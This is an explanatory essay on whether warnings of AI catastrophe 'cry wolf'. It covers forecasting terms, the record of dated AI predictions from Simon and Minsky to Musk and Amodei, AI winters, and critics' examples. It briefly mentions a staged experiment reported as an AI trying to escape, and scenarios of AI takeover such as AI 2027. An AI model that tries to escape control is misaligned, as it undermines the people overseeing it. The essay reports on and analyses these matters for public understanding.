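# Credibility costs when predicted AI emergencies do not arrive on schedule

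## What does it mean to say that AI warnings may cry wolf?

Some researchers, company executives and campaigners warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some of them expect systems capable of it within a few years. If those years pass without a catastrophe, listeners may stop believing such warnings, including later ones with better evidence. People on several sides of the debate call this the problem of crying wolf.

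The phrase comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who repeatedly lies to villagers that a wolf is attacking his flock. When a real wolf comes, they don't believe his calls for help, and the wolf eats the sheep. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, points out in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that people now apply the phrase to anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine, with little suggestion that the person lied. One of her readers wanted to return to the original meaning, in which crying wolf is announcing a wolf you don't believe in. In that reader's view, people who report their beliefs accurately have nothing to fear, since listeners can look at their record and adjust.

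Listeners should draw different conclusions from a lie and an honest mistake. Villagers who catch the boy lying have reason to doubt everything he says about wolves. If he was sincere but wrong, they have learned something about his judgement, or perhaps only his luck, but nothing about his honesty.

### Dates, probabilities and alarms

Most of the warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, but definitions differ. Columbia Journalism Review (2025) describes a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task, while OpenAI's charter requires only that it outperform people at most economically valuable work. Two people using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same system made a forecast of AGI come true.

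An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The most informative way to give one is to spread probabilities over years. Here is an invented example, from a forecaster writing at the start of 2027:

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
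| 2032 or later, or never | 46% | 100% |

The forecaster's modal date for AGI, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median date is 2031, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because AGI could be delayed by decades but cannot arrive earlier than now. A journalist who writes "expert's most likely year for AGI is 2028" has reported the forecast correctly. But the forecaster gave a 72% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2028, so if it doesn't, most readers will think she was wrong even though the outcome she considered more likely has occurred. People who know only the title of *AI 2027*, a cautionary forecast whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, have seen a year but no probabilities.

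A false alarm is a warning after which the event does not occur in the stated place or period. A missed event is one that occurs without a warning. Neither term implies blame. A lookout who shouts only when certain will raise few false alarms but miss many wolves. Shouting sooner would catch more wolves but raise more false alarms, so the lookout needs better eyesight to reduce both errors.

### From a missed date to a weak response

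The worry about AI warnings involves five steps. Someone warns that an emergency will happen by a certain date. The date passes and nothing happens. Listeners then trust the source less, and perhaps everyone who sounds like the source. Later, someone gives a better-founded warning. People respond too weakly to it. Each step depends on the ones before it, and any of them may not happen. If each were 80% likely given the earlier steps (an invented figure), all five would happen about one time in three.

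A warning may not have failed at all, because it gave no date or its date has not yet come. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on the foundations of deep learning, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away. That range runs to 2043, so his prediction can't be called a false alarm before then.

A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people heeded the warning. Before the year 2000, programmers spent more than a decade repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little broke on 1 January, and many people remember the episode as a panic. A reply to Grace's essay describes the general pattern, in which people respond to a correct warning, the disaster does not appear, and the less informed conclude that somebody cried wolf.

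Whether listeners discount the source after a false alarm is an empirical question, and the closest thing to a test is research on disaster warnings, where false alarms are common. Even people who worry about AI have doubts about whether this happens. In the comments on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor wished that someone prominent would express both long timelines and grave concern, so that somebody would still have credibility after a missed date. The same contributor then wondered whether credibility really works this way, since it doesn't seem to in many other fields.

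The fourth step, the better-founded warning, requires the danger to be real. If it isn't, listeners who stopped paying attention have lost nothing and saved some effort. The fourth step also requires the evidence to improve before the catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe came without a clearer warning, that would be a different kind of failure.

At the last step, the response may be weak for reasons other than disbelief. Another reply to Grace supposes that losing the flock is a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as a false alarm, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as a wasted trip up the hill. The shepherd should then call out once the chance of a wolf reaches 1%, while the neighbours should come only once it reaches 10%. They may trust his judgement completely and still not come. A government that ignores a sound warning about AI could be in the neighbours' position, and in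 that case restoring the credibility of those who warn it would not make it act.

### Who has stated the worry

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, made the argument in 2023. That year, many prominent AI scientists and chief executives publicly endorsed concern about extinction, and political leaders promised to look into it. He feared that the campaign had succeeded too early. He thought AI able to threaten human existence was most likely more than ten years away, though he did not rule out something sooner. He noticed that colleagues outside the field were getting the impression that it would arrive soon.

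He then imagined 2028. AI has brought the benefits people expected and the nearer-term harms that AI ethics researchers had emphasised all along, but nothing close to extinction has happened. The alarm of 2023 has begun to look silly, and politicians who staked their reputations on it are embarrassed. In his scenario, the risk is becoming acute at this point and broad support matters most, but that support is harder to win because people remember how foolish the earlier alarm looked.

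Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the imagined mood to the way people remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome that modelled population, pollution and the depletion of resources. The report put the limits within the next hundred years if trends did not change. That period is not over, so a warning can gain a reputation for failure before its date has passed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) shows how such a reputation spreads to other subjects. The essay lists fear of AI last in a series that includes nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming, and asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. It grants that each prediction needs evaluation on its own reasoning, but a busy reader could easily forget that and remember only the list.

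Technology columnist Kevin Roose moderated the panel in The New York Times' *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), recorded at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that December. He said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because people were starting to discount their predictions as new systems "keep not ending the world". Roose takes advanced AI seriously himself, and a few months later, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts, he was warning that nearly everyone underestimated AGI. He attributed this doubt to a series of product releases that did not end in catastrophe, rather than to any particular missed date, so it could arise even if no forecaster had ever named a year.

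MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in December 2025 with a set of interviews by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worried about a crying-wolf moment when aggressive timelines fail, and added that people concerned about AI safety who never gave a short timeline would lose credibility. This loss of trust in people who did not make the failed prediction but are grouped with those who did is called spillover. David Krueger, an AI researcher, voiced the same worry about missed dates.

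Toner's point matters because many of the people who warn about AI do not think their case depends on a date. In the introduction to the interviews, which Lovely reprinted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Toner says that AGI would deserve a great deal of work if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that the argument "isn't about imminence". If AGI does not arrive in 2027, neither of them will have been proved wrong, but the public may not distinguish them from the people who expected it by then.

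Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of short timelines, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that "doomsday noise" has already drowned out calmer predictions and that the alarm mainly made AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. If he is right, premature alarm does damage before any predicted date has passed. Marcus still wants more work on AI safety and thinks even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time.

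### Would visible progress protect the early warnings?

Readers of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument soon objected that his 2028 scenario was implausible. One replied that even if transformative AI is 20 or 30 years off, AI in 2033 will be doing impressive things and people will sense that more is coming, so few will think that the advocates of 2023 cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that this was plausible to likely, and a strong counter-argument. Another reader argued that even if research stalled altogether, companies would still be spreading assistants, AI companions and automation through ordinary life, so nobody would conclude that the fuss had been about nothing.

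A third reader disagreed. He argued that impressive systems are mostly useful, and that people who benefit from AI every day without encountering the predicted harms will become less willing to believe in them. He expected these people to say that the "doomers" slowed down something wonderful and harmless. An opponent answered that widely used AI will also be involved in harmful events, and cited a chatbot that had apparently facilitated a suicide. The reply was that the warnings were about other kinds of harm, which the public would still have little experience of.

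The two sides are talking about different parts of the warning. Anyone who predicts catastrophe from AI claims that the systems will become both very powerful and dangerous. Rapid progress supports the claim about power. Years of safe use are evidence against the claim about danger, but only weak evidence if the danger is supposed to begin at a level of ability that no system has yet reached.

So far events have supported the objectors. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that led to a burst of debate and political activity. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* notes that such claims had been around for years, at least since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and suggests that people may have listened this time because they were uneasy about how fast AI was advancing. This is a guess by a magazine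 writer who thinks the alarm is misplaced, and it comes from a period of fast progress. It tells us little about how people would react after a long plateau, the case Ó hÉigeartaigh had most reason to fear.

### Four kinds of statement

Much of the disagreement over who has cried wolf comes from treating four different kinds of statement as one. The simplest kind is a forecast with a date, such as "AGI by the end of 2028, 28% likely." Anyone can check the outcome, though one outcome is weak evidence about whether 28% was a good estimate.

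A warning of an unlikely but grave event works differently, because the speaker expects that the event probably won't happen. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Kat Woods, 2022) illustrates this with a fable. The boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, but the villagers hear a claim of certainty and dismiss him as an alarmist when no wolf comes. When the wolf later arrives, they have given up their precautions. Grace calculates that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack.

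A precautionary rule is a proposal about what people should do, not a prediction. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed audits and security requirements for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. By one estimate, Meta had already released a model above the lower figure, Llama 2-70B, and no disaster followed. It is fair to call that line too low, but The Future Society had not predicted a disaster, just as a town that requires fire doors is not predicting a fire. The rule did imply that serious danger was possible at that scale, and each harmless model above the line makes that a little harder to believe.

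Companies also make promises about their products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 that the model felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every topic. Many users were disappointed, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete. Altman had been promoting a product. His overstatement may be a reason to expect slower progress and to revise timelines that relied on companies' claims, but it has no bearing on whether a more capable system would be safe.

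Real statements often mix these kinds. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what other people think possible, but because the sentence includes a date, many listeners will take it for a forecast and check it in 2030. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon with an estimate, which Prospect gives as a greater than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade. If his figure were 15%, he would think survival far more likely, so ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

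It is also hard to hold people accountable for warnings about what might happen. Grace, who wants more such warnings, admits that someone who only warns of possibilities can raise any number of alarms and never be wrong. She proposes collecting many of the predictions that people and movements have made and scoring them.

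## How have dated predictions about AI turned out?

People have made dated predictions about AI since the 1950s, but the record is messy. Some of the best-known early predictions are quoted with the wrong year, and a journalist may have invented the most famous one.

### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture in 1957 that he wrote with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in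 psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again in the equivalent position. That is a fair verdict if the ten-year deadline didn't matter, but it would have mattered to anyone who had planned around it.

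Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an anonymous web page, dates this to his 1965 book on automation and counts it as a failed prediction in 1985. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked up many of the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) and traced the sentence to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. He found that Simon went straight on to predict that people would keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Simon was applying the economist's principle of comparative advantage, under which people end up in the jobs where machines outdo them by the least, even if machines could do every job. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*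 (2002), Langlois admires the essay as an early picture of the machine-aided economy of the late twentieth century. Simon's sentence about machines' abilities was still wrong if taken literally, but he was not forecasting a world without human workers.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any had. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. The most quoted prediction comes from a 1970 *Life* article by the journalist Brad Darrach, which quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary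 or out of context, and Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky's 1961 and 1967 statements are better evidence of his optimism, though they are much vaguer.

The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful than either of them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (between about 1972 and 1989), if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that machines would be able to take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good stated his uncertainty and revised his date when progress disappointed him, but his ranges were still too narrow.

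Most of their colleagues were less hopeful, so the boldest predictions of the 1960s were a poor guide to what experts thought. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected computers to show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

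### What did the misses cost?

The usual explanation for "AI winters", periods when funding for the field collapsed, is that researchers promised too much and lost their backers' trust, which is partly true.

Many accounts date the first AI winter from about 1973, when the applied mathematician James Lighthill published a critical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Lighthill wrote that researchers had begun with high hopes that remained far from fulfilled, and he was suspicious of new predictions of human-level machines because earlier ones had failed. But the review was prompted by grant applications, not by a missed deadline. Lighthill explains at the start of his part of the Council's *Artificial Intelligence* that it was receiving more and more applications in AI, from so many disciplines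 that it needed a general view of the field. The Council would probably have wanted one even if Simon had not made his prediction about chess.

American funders cut their support for several reasons, which Muehlhauser collects from the standard histories. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Disappointment clearly led to this cut, because funders had paid for a particular product and could see that it did not exist. Funding for neural networks largely disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits, which was a technical finding rather than a broken promise. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the military research agency DARPA to fund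 work tied to military missions instead of more basic research. This would have hurt AI laboratories even if their predictions had been modest.

It isn't clear that there was much of an AI winter. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist and historian of the field, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and thought the promise of useful applications had kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, remembered explosive growth. Broken promises plausibly explain most of the cut to translation funding and some of the British cut, but little of what Congress did.

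The British cut did not last either. Fear of a rival and some profitable products were enough to bring funders back within about ten years. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had withdrawn after the Lighthill report. By then expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders, were saving companies money.

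The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built working parallel computers but nothing close to the promised machines that would reason and converse with people. This failure can't have caused the second AI winter, because the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed in 1987. At a 1984 panel, where the term "AI winter" originated, the AI scientist Drew McDermott had already warned colleagues that inflated expectations might end in disaster.

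Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because they had learned from the field's earlier mistakes. One large collection of predictions contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Karnofsky (2016) still devoted a section of *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to past "false alarms" and the burden of argument they create.

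### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested it on 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year of 50% likelihood when one was given.

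Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the following 75 years, a ten-year window would have held about 13% of them, so they do cluster, although nobody should expect an even spread. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

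Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert judgement. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

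Armstrong then redid the count with people sorted by what they actually worked on. He warned that the data were very sparse.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The joke fits the predictions of futurists and people who had chosen to work on AGI. But among other AI researchers, almost as many predicted that human-level AI was more than 75 years away as predicted that it was 10 to 25 years away.

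Public predictions about AI probably give earlier dates than most experts would, because people with a surprising view have more reason to publish it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes 65 public predictions that remained after duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries were removed, and compares them with surveys of similar groups. About half of the surveys gave dates around a decade later than the public predictions, and the rest roughly agreed with them.

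The editors also checked whether the pioneers had been unusually hopeful. All six predictions made before 1980 had AI arriving in less than 30 years, the median for the collection. If each prediction were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. But this calculation treats the six as independent, and the early AI scientists were a small circle who talked to one another. Muehlhauser has a similar complaint about the whole collection, since about 70% of it comes from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He drew no strong conclusions from the collection's patterns.

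A long list of failed AGI dates can't show that people generally expect AGI too soon. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions that had already failed, and there were no successes to set against them because human-level AI did not exist. Until it arrives, every prediction that comes due must count as too early. A prediction of 2150 may be a century too late, but nobody can show that yet. The median date in their collection is 2030, so about half of its predictions have not come due. To test for a bias toward early dates, we need predictions about smaller steps, which can turn out to be too early or too late.

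### Promises for the years up to 2027

Several prominent people have predicted when AI would take over particular kinds of work. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus recalls a 2012 promise that we would all have driverless cars by 2017. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in some cities, but nearly all car owners still drive themselves.

In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists, who also examine patients, advise other doctors and handle unusual cases. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly, meaning only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

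The heads of AI companies have made even bolder predictions. The table includes some by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Missed for the job as a whole; close for some image reading |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025, or within two years | Missed |
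| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Unclear: companies adopted agents, but he gave no measure of a material change |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Missed for the software industry; much closer inside AI companies |
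| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", matching Nobel prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |

Altman and Amodei hedged part of what they said with "may", which makes a miss hard to prove. Judging the whole industry by Anthropic would also make Amodei's forecast look far more accurate than it was. Staff at an AI company use the newest tools on software they know well, and they can easily mistake their own experience for everyone's.

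### Progress that came sooner than forecast

Experts have also badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 1997, the year Deep Blue won at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. It happened 19 years later. His prediction was off by more years than Simon's, but it is less famous.

Forecasts of AI scores on standard tests give cleaner evidence because they specify a date and a number. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted about 13%, and the best score was 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked a similar question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The forecast was 14%, and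 AI reached 33%.

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked AI researchers how many years it would be until various milestones had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) scored the answers and judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. He also thought the results slightly supported the researchers' view of which areas would advance fastest.

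Sceptics rarely give dates, and when they do the dates are often too distant to test. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) describes a frequent argument that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away. That claim can't be confirmed within the lifetime of anyone now making it, though AI could refute it sooner. By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would earn top grades on five out of six of his exams by 2029. The version of ChatGPT then available had scored a D on one of them, and within a few months GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

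The programmer Taylor Lunt took a similar risk in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025). He predicts that by the end of 2027 most people will acknowledge that large language models have reached a plateau, that AI will not have substantially sped up software projects, and that he still won't be able to buy a car that drives well enough that he doesn't have to. More than a year remains, but the fast progress of 2026 already counts against the plateau prediction. The car prediction looks more likely to hold. Although Lunt doubts the dates others have given, he expects AI to become a major problem eventually and says that being right about 2027 would not change what people should do about safety.

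### How far have expected dates moved?

We can also learn about earlier forecasts from how people later revised them. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the year by which unaided machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey, and 2042 in a later one. The answers depend heavily on the exact question, so a headline that quotes only one date can mislead. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the researchers' answer was 2116, nearly 70 years later.

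On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was several decades away in 2020. By the start of 2025 it had fallen to around 2031. It then moved later by about two years during 2025, as some of the year's boldest expectations failed. Forecasters there adjust their dates in response to disappointments as well as successes.

Still, timelines have shortened considerably overall. Toner observed in 2025 that "long" timelines had become short. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within our lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. She points to a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Even the 10 or 20 years that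 Marcus mentions would have counted as a short timeline then.

A reader of Toner's post objected that this was true only of people in technology circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The reader thought the physicists might be unfamiliar with the latest AI, but that people in technology might also underestimate how hard physics is.

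A careful forecaster should not be able to predict which way her estimate will move next, because if she could, she would move it now. Estimates that keep moving earlier for years therefore suggest that the originally predicted dates were too late. This is weaker evidence than a benchmark score, because the whole group could have been swayed by the same enthusiasm, as Simon's circle was.

### Tests, jobs and warnings

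Recent forecasters mostly expected AI to do well on tests later than it did, and to do jobs sooner than it has. AI beat the expected scores in mathematics and programming, while progress in driverless cars, radiology and robotics was slower than promised. One likely reason is that tests measure a skill in isolation and allow some mistakes. A driver or doctor must also handle rare situations in which one mistake can kill somebody, and employers, regulators and insurers take time to trust a machine with that. The pattern has exceptions, since the researchers of 2016 also expected progress in games too soon, and it may look stronger than it is because people tend to remember the forecasts that missed by the most. Still, it gives some reason to treat forecasts of when AI will be able to do something in a laboratory differently from forecasts of when it will do it across the economy.

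Nearly all the early misses were promises of success, such as Simon's and Minsky's predictions of what AI would achieve. In the AI winters, funders were reacting to paying for results they did not get. Someone who prepares for a catastrophe that never comes has also spent money, but got the outcome they wanted. The speakers' motives differ too, because an executive who promises a brilliant product attracts customers and investors whether or not it arrives on time. So the winters are poor evidence of how people react to a failed warning of harm.

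Anyone who warns that AI will be dangerous by a certain year must estimate how capable it will be by then. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to be cautious about his estimates of how quickly AI will take over a job.

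## Have the people who warn of AI catastrophe missed their own dates?

Simon, Musk and Amodei missed dates for what AI would be able to do. A warning of catastrophe fails in a different way, when someone predicts that AI will do terrible harm by a certain time and that time passes without it. In early 2025, a writer who worries about AI herself looked for examples. She had seen many accusations that AI safety advocates cry wolf, and she picked out five from a newsletter, Twitter, Forbes and a podcast. None of the accusers cited a failed prediction. She then asked people on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had turned out false. They sent complaints, some of which she thought fair, but no prediction that met her standard.

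This was a weak test, as she partly admitted. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and her followers mostly shared her views, so anyone who keeps a list of embarrassing predictions probably missed it. She also relied on her own reading, which she thought came close to a full audit of the debate, though she could not prove it. Her strict standard also excluded vague hints that disaster was near, which may be most of what irritates critics.

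The timing of the search is a bigger problem. Most public alarm about AI dates from 2023 or later, and people who gave dates usually allowed at least several years. In early 2025 those dates were still in the future, so she would have found few failures even if nearly all the predictions were going to fail. She did show that critics were making the accusation without examples, even though one good example would have greatly helped their case. She also gave her own side a deadline, writing that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

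### What the usual examples claimed

Critics who offer evidence tend to cite the same few cases. The oldest is GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version until November, and many people remember the company saying that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI was worried about misinformation and similar misuse and wanted time to study them, so even if this was a false alarm, it was not a warning of catastrophe.

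In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gave no date for a disaster and did not describe existing systems as an immediate danger. People now cite it as a failed prediction because the companies carried on and nothing terrible happened, but the six months were only the proposed length of the pause. The short statement on extinction risk that many AI scientists and executives signed that May gave no date either, and neither did the article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who wanted a much longer halt.

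The Future Society's threshold of 10^23 operations comes closer to a false claim. In a 2023 report, the organization said that models above that threshold could threaten human existence if their goals conflicted badly with what people want. It asked developers to withdraw any such model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". The claim about danger now looks wrong for the smallest of these models. The writer who searched for failed predictions agreed that the threshold was a mistake and thought it had made her side look alarmist, but she did not count it as a prediction.

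The worst example she received came from a reply about StopAI, a protest group. It said StopAI had claimed that every model above 10^23 operations risked a sudden leap in ability that would end in human extinction, had demanded that companies delete all such models, and had later removed this from its website. She couldn't confirm the account, but it didn't surprise her, and she called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf she had found. She asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe. That is reasonable, although the public may not know which groups are the fringe.

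Hinton is much easier to defend, because people accused him of warning "for months" about something he had placed 5 to 20 years away. Yudkowsky is harder to judge. He has often refused to give dates, and he thinks an AI could start improving itself at almost any point and soon overpower everyone. Critics have a right to be suspicious of a disaster that can be postponed forever. But he has sometimes named dates. Around 2000 he estimated that a self-improving AI would leave humans behind in 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He was wrong about both, though the first forecast was about AI's abilities rather than a catastrophe, and the second was about a different technology. In 2017 he also made a public bet with Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 1 January 2030, a date that has not yet passed.

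An AI researcher complained that a popular Twitter account had made his experiment sound as if an AI had tried to escape in the real world, and said that the account often came close to crying wolf. Another reader looked up the tweet and found that it quoted the researcher almost word for word, leaving out only that he had set up the situation. Exaggerated reports of present events, which an audit of forecasts would miss, probably do some of the damage that people attribute to missed dates.

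### A charge without examples

Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, made a far broader accusation in March 2026 when he wrote that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception", because the future they imagined keeps failing to appear. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reprints long passages from his essay, which is about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Mock also argues that years of talk about world-changing AI made the US government want to control it.

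Those passages contain no dated predictions. Mock mentions SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and complains that it put theoretical dangers ahead of present harms, but a proposed law isn't a forecast.

Marcus endorsed the charge and added material from an essay he had drafted in the summer of 2025. In the draft, he noted that language models miscounted letters, made illegal chess moves, invented facts and coped badly with unfamiliar situations. He concluded that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". These weaknesses were reasons to expect short timelines to fail, but they couldn't show that any had failed, since timelines of that length would end in 2027 or 2028. He names no forecast of catastrophe whose date has passed.

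He built the draft around a tweet he called absurd, by Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute. In *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (August 2025), Tegmark says "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". Those two years end in August 2027, but even then it will be hard to tell whether he was right, because people could have built a system they might lose control of without having lost control of it.

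Mock has a better case if he means forecasts of what AI can do. Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Amodei, who also warns of catastrophe, have both missed dates of that kind. But "nearly without exception" is a claim about the whole record, and Kokotajlo is a large exception. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a year-by-year story of how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that, apart from some errors, it reads like a basically reasonable history of the following four years. Two of the three errors it lists were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected: the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The third was a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, was working with Kokotajlo at the time and is not a neutral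 judge, but readers can check the errors he lists.

### What AI 2027 said would happen

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is likely to become the critics' main example. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that they wrote it because many people said AI might take over but few had worked out step by step how this would happen. He also hoped that a story would reach more people than an abstract argument and feel more pressing to them.

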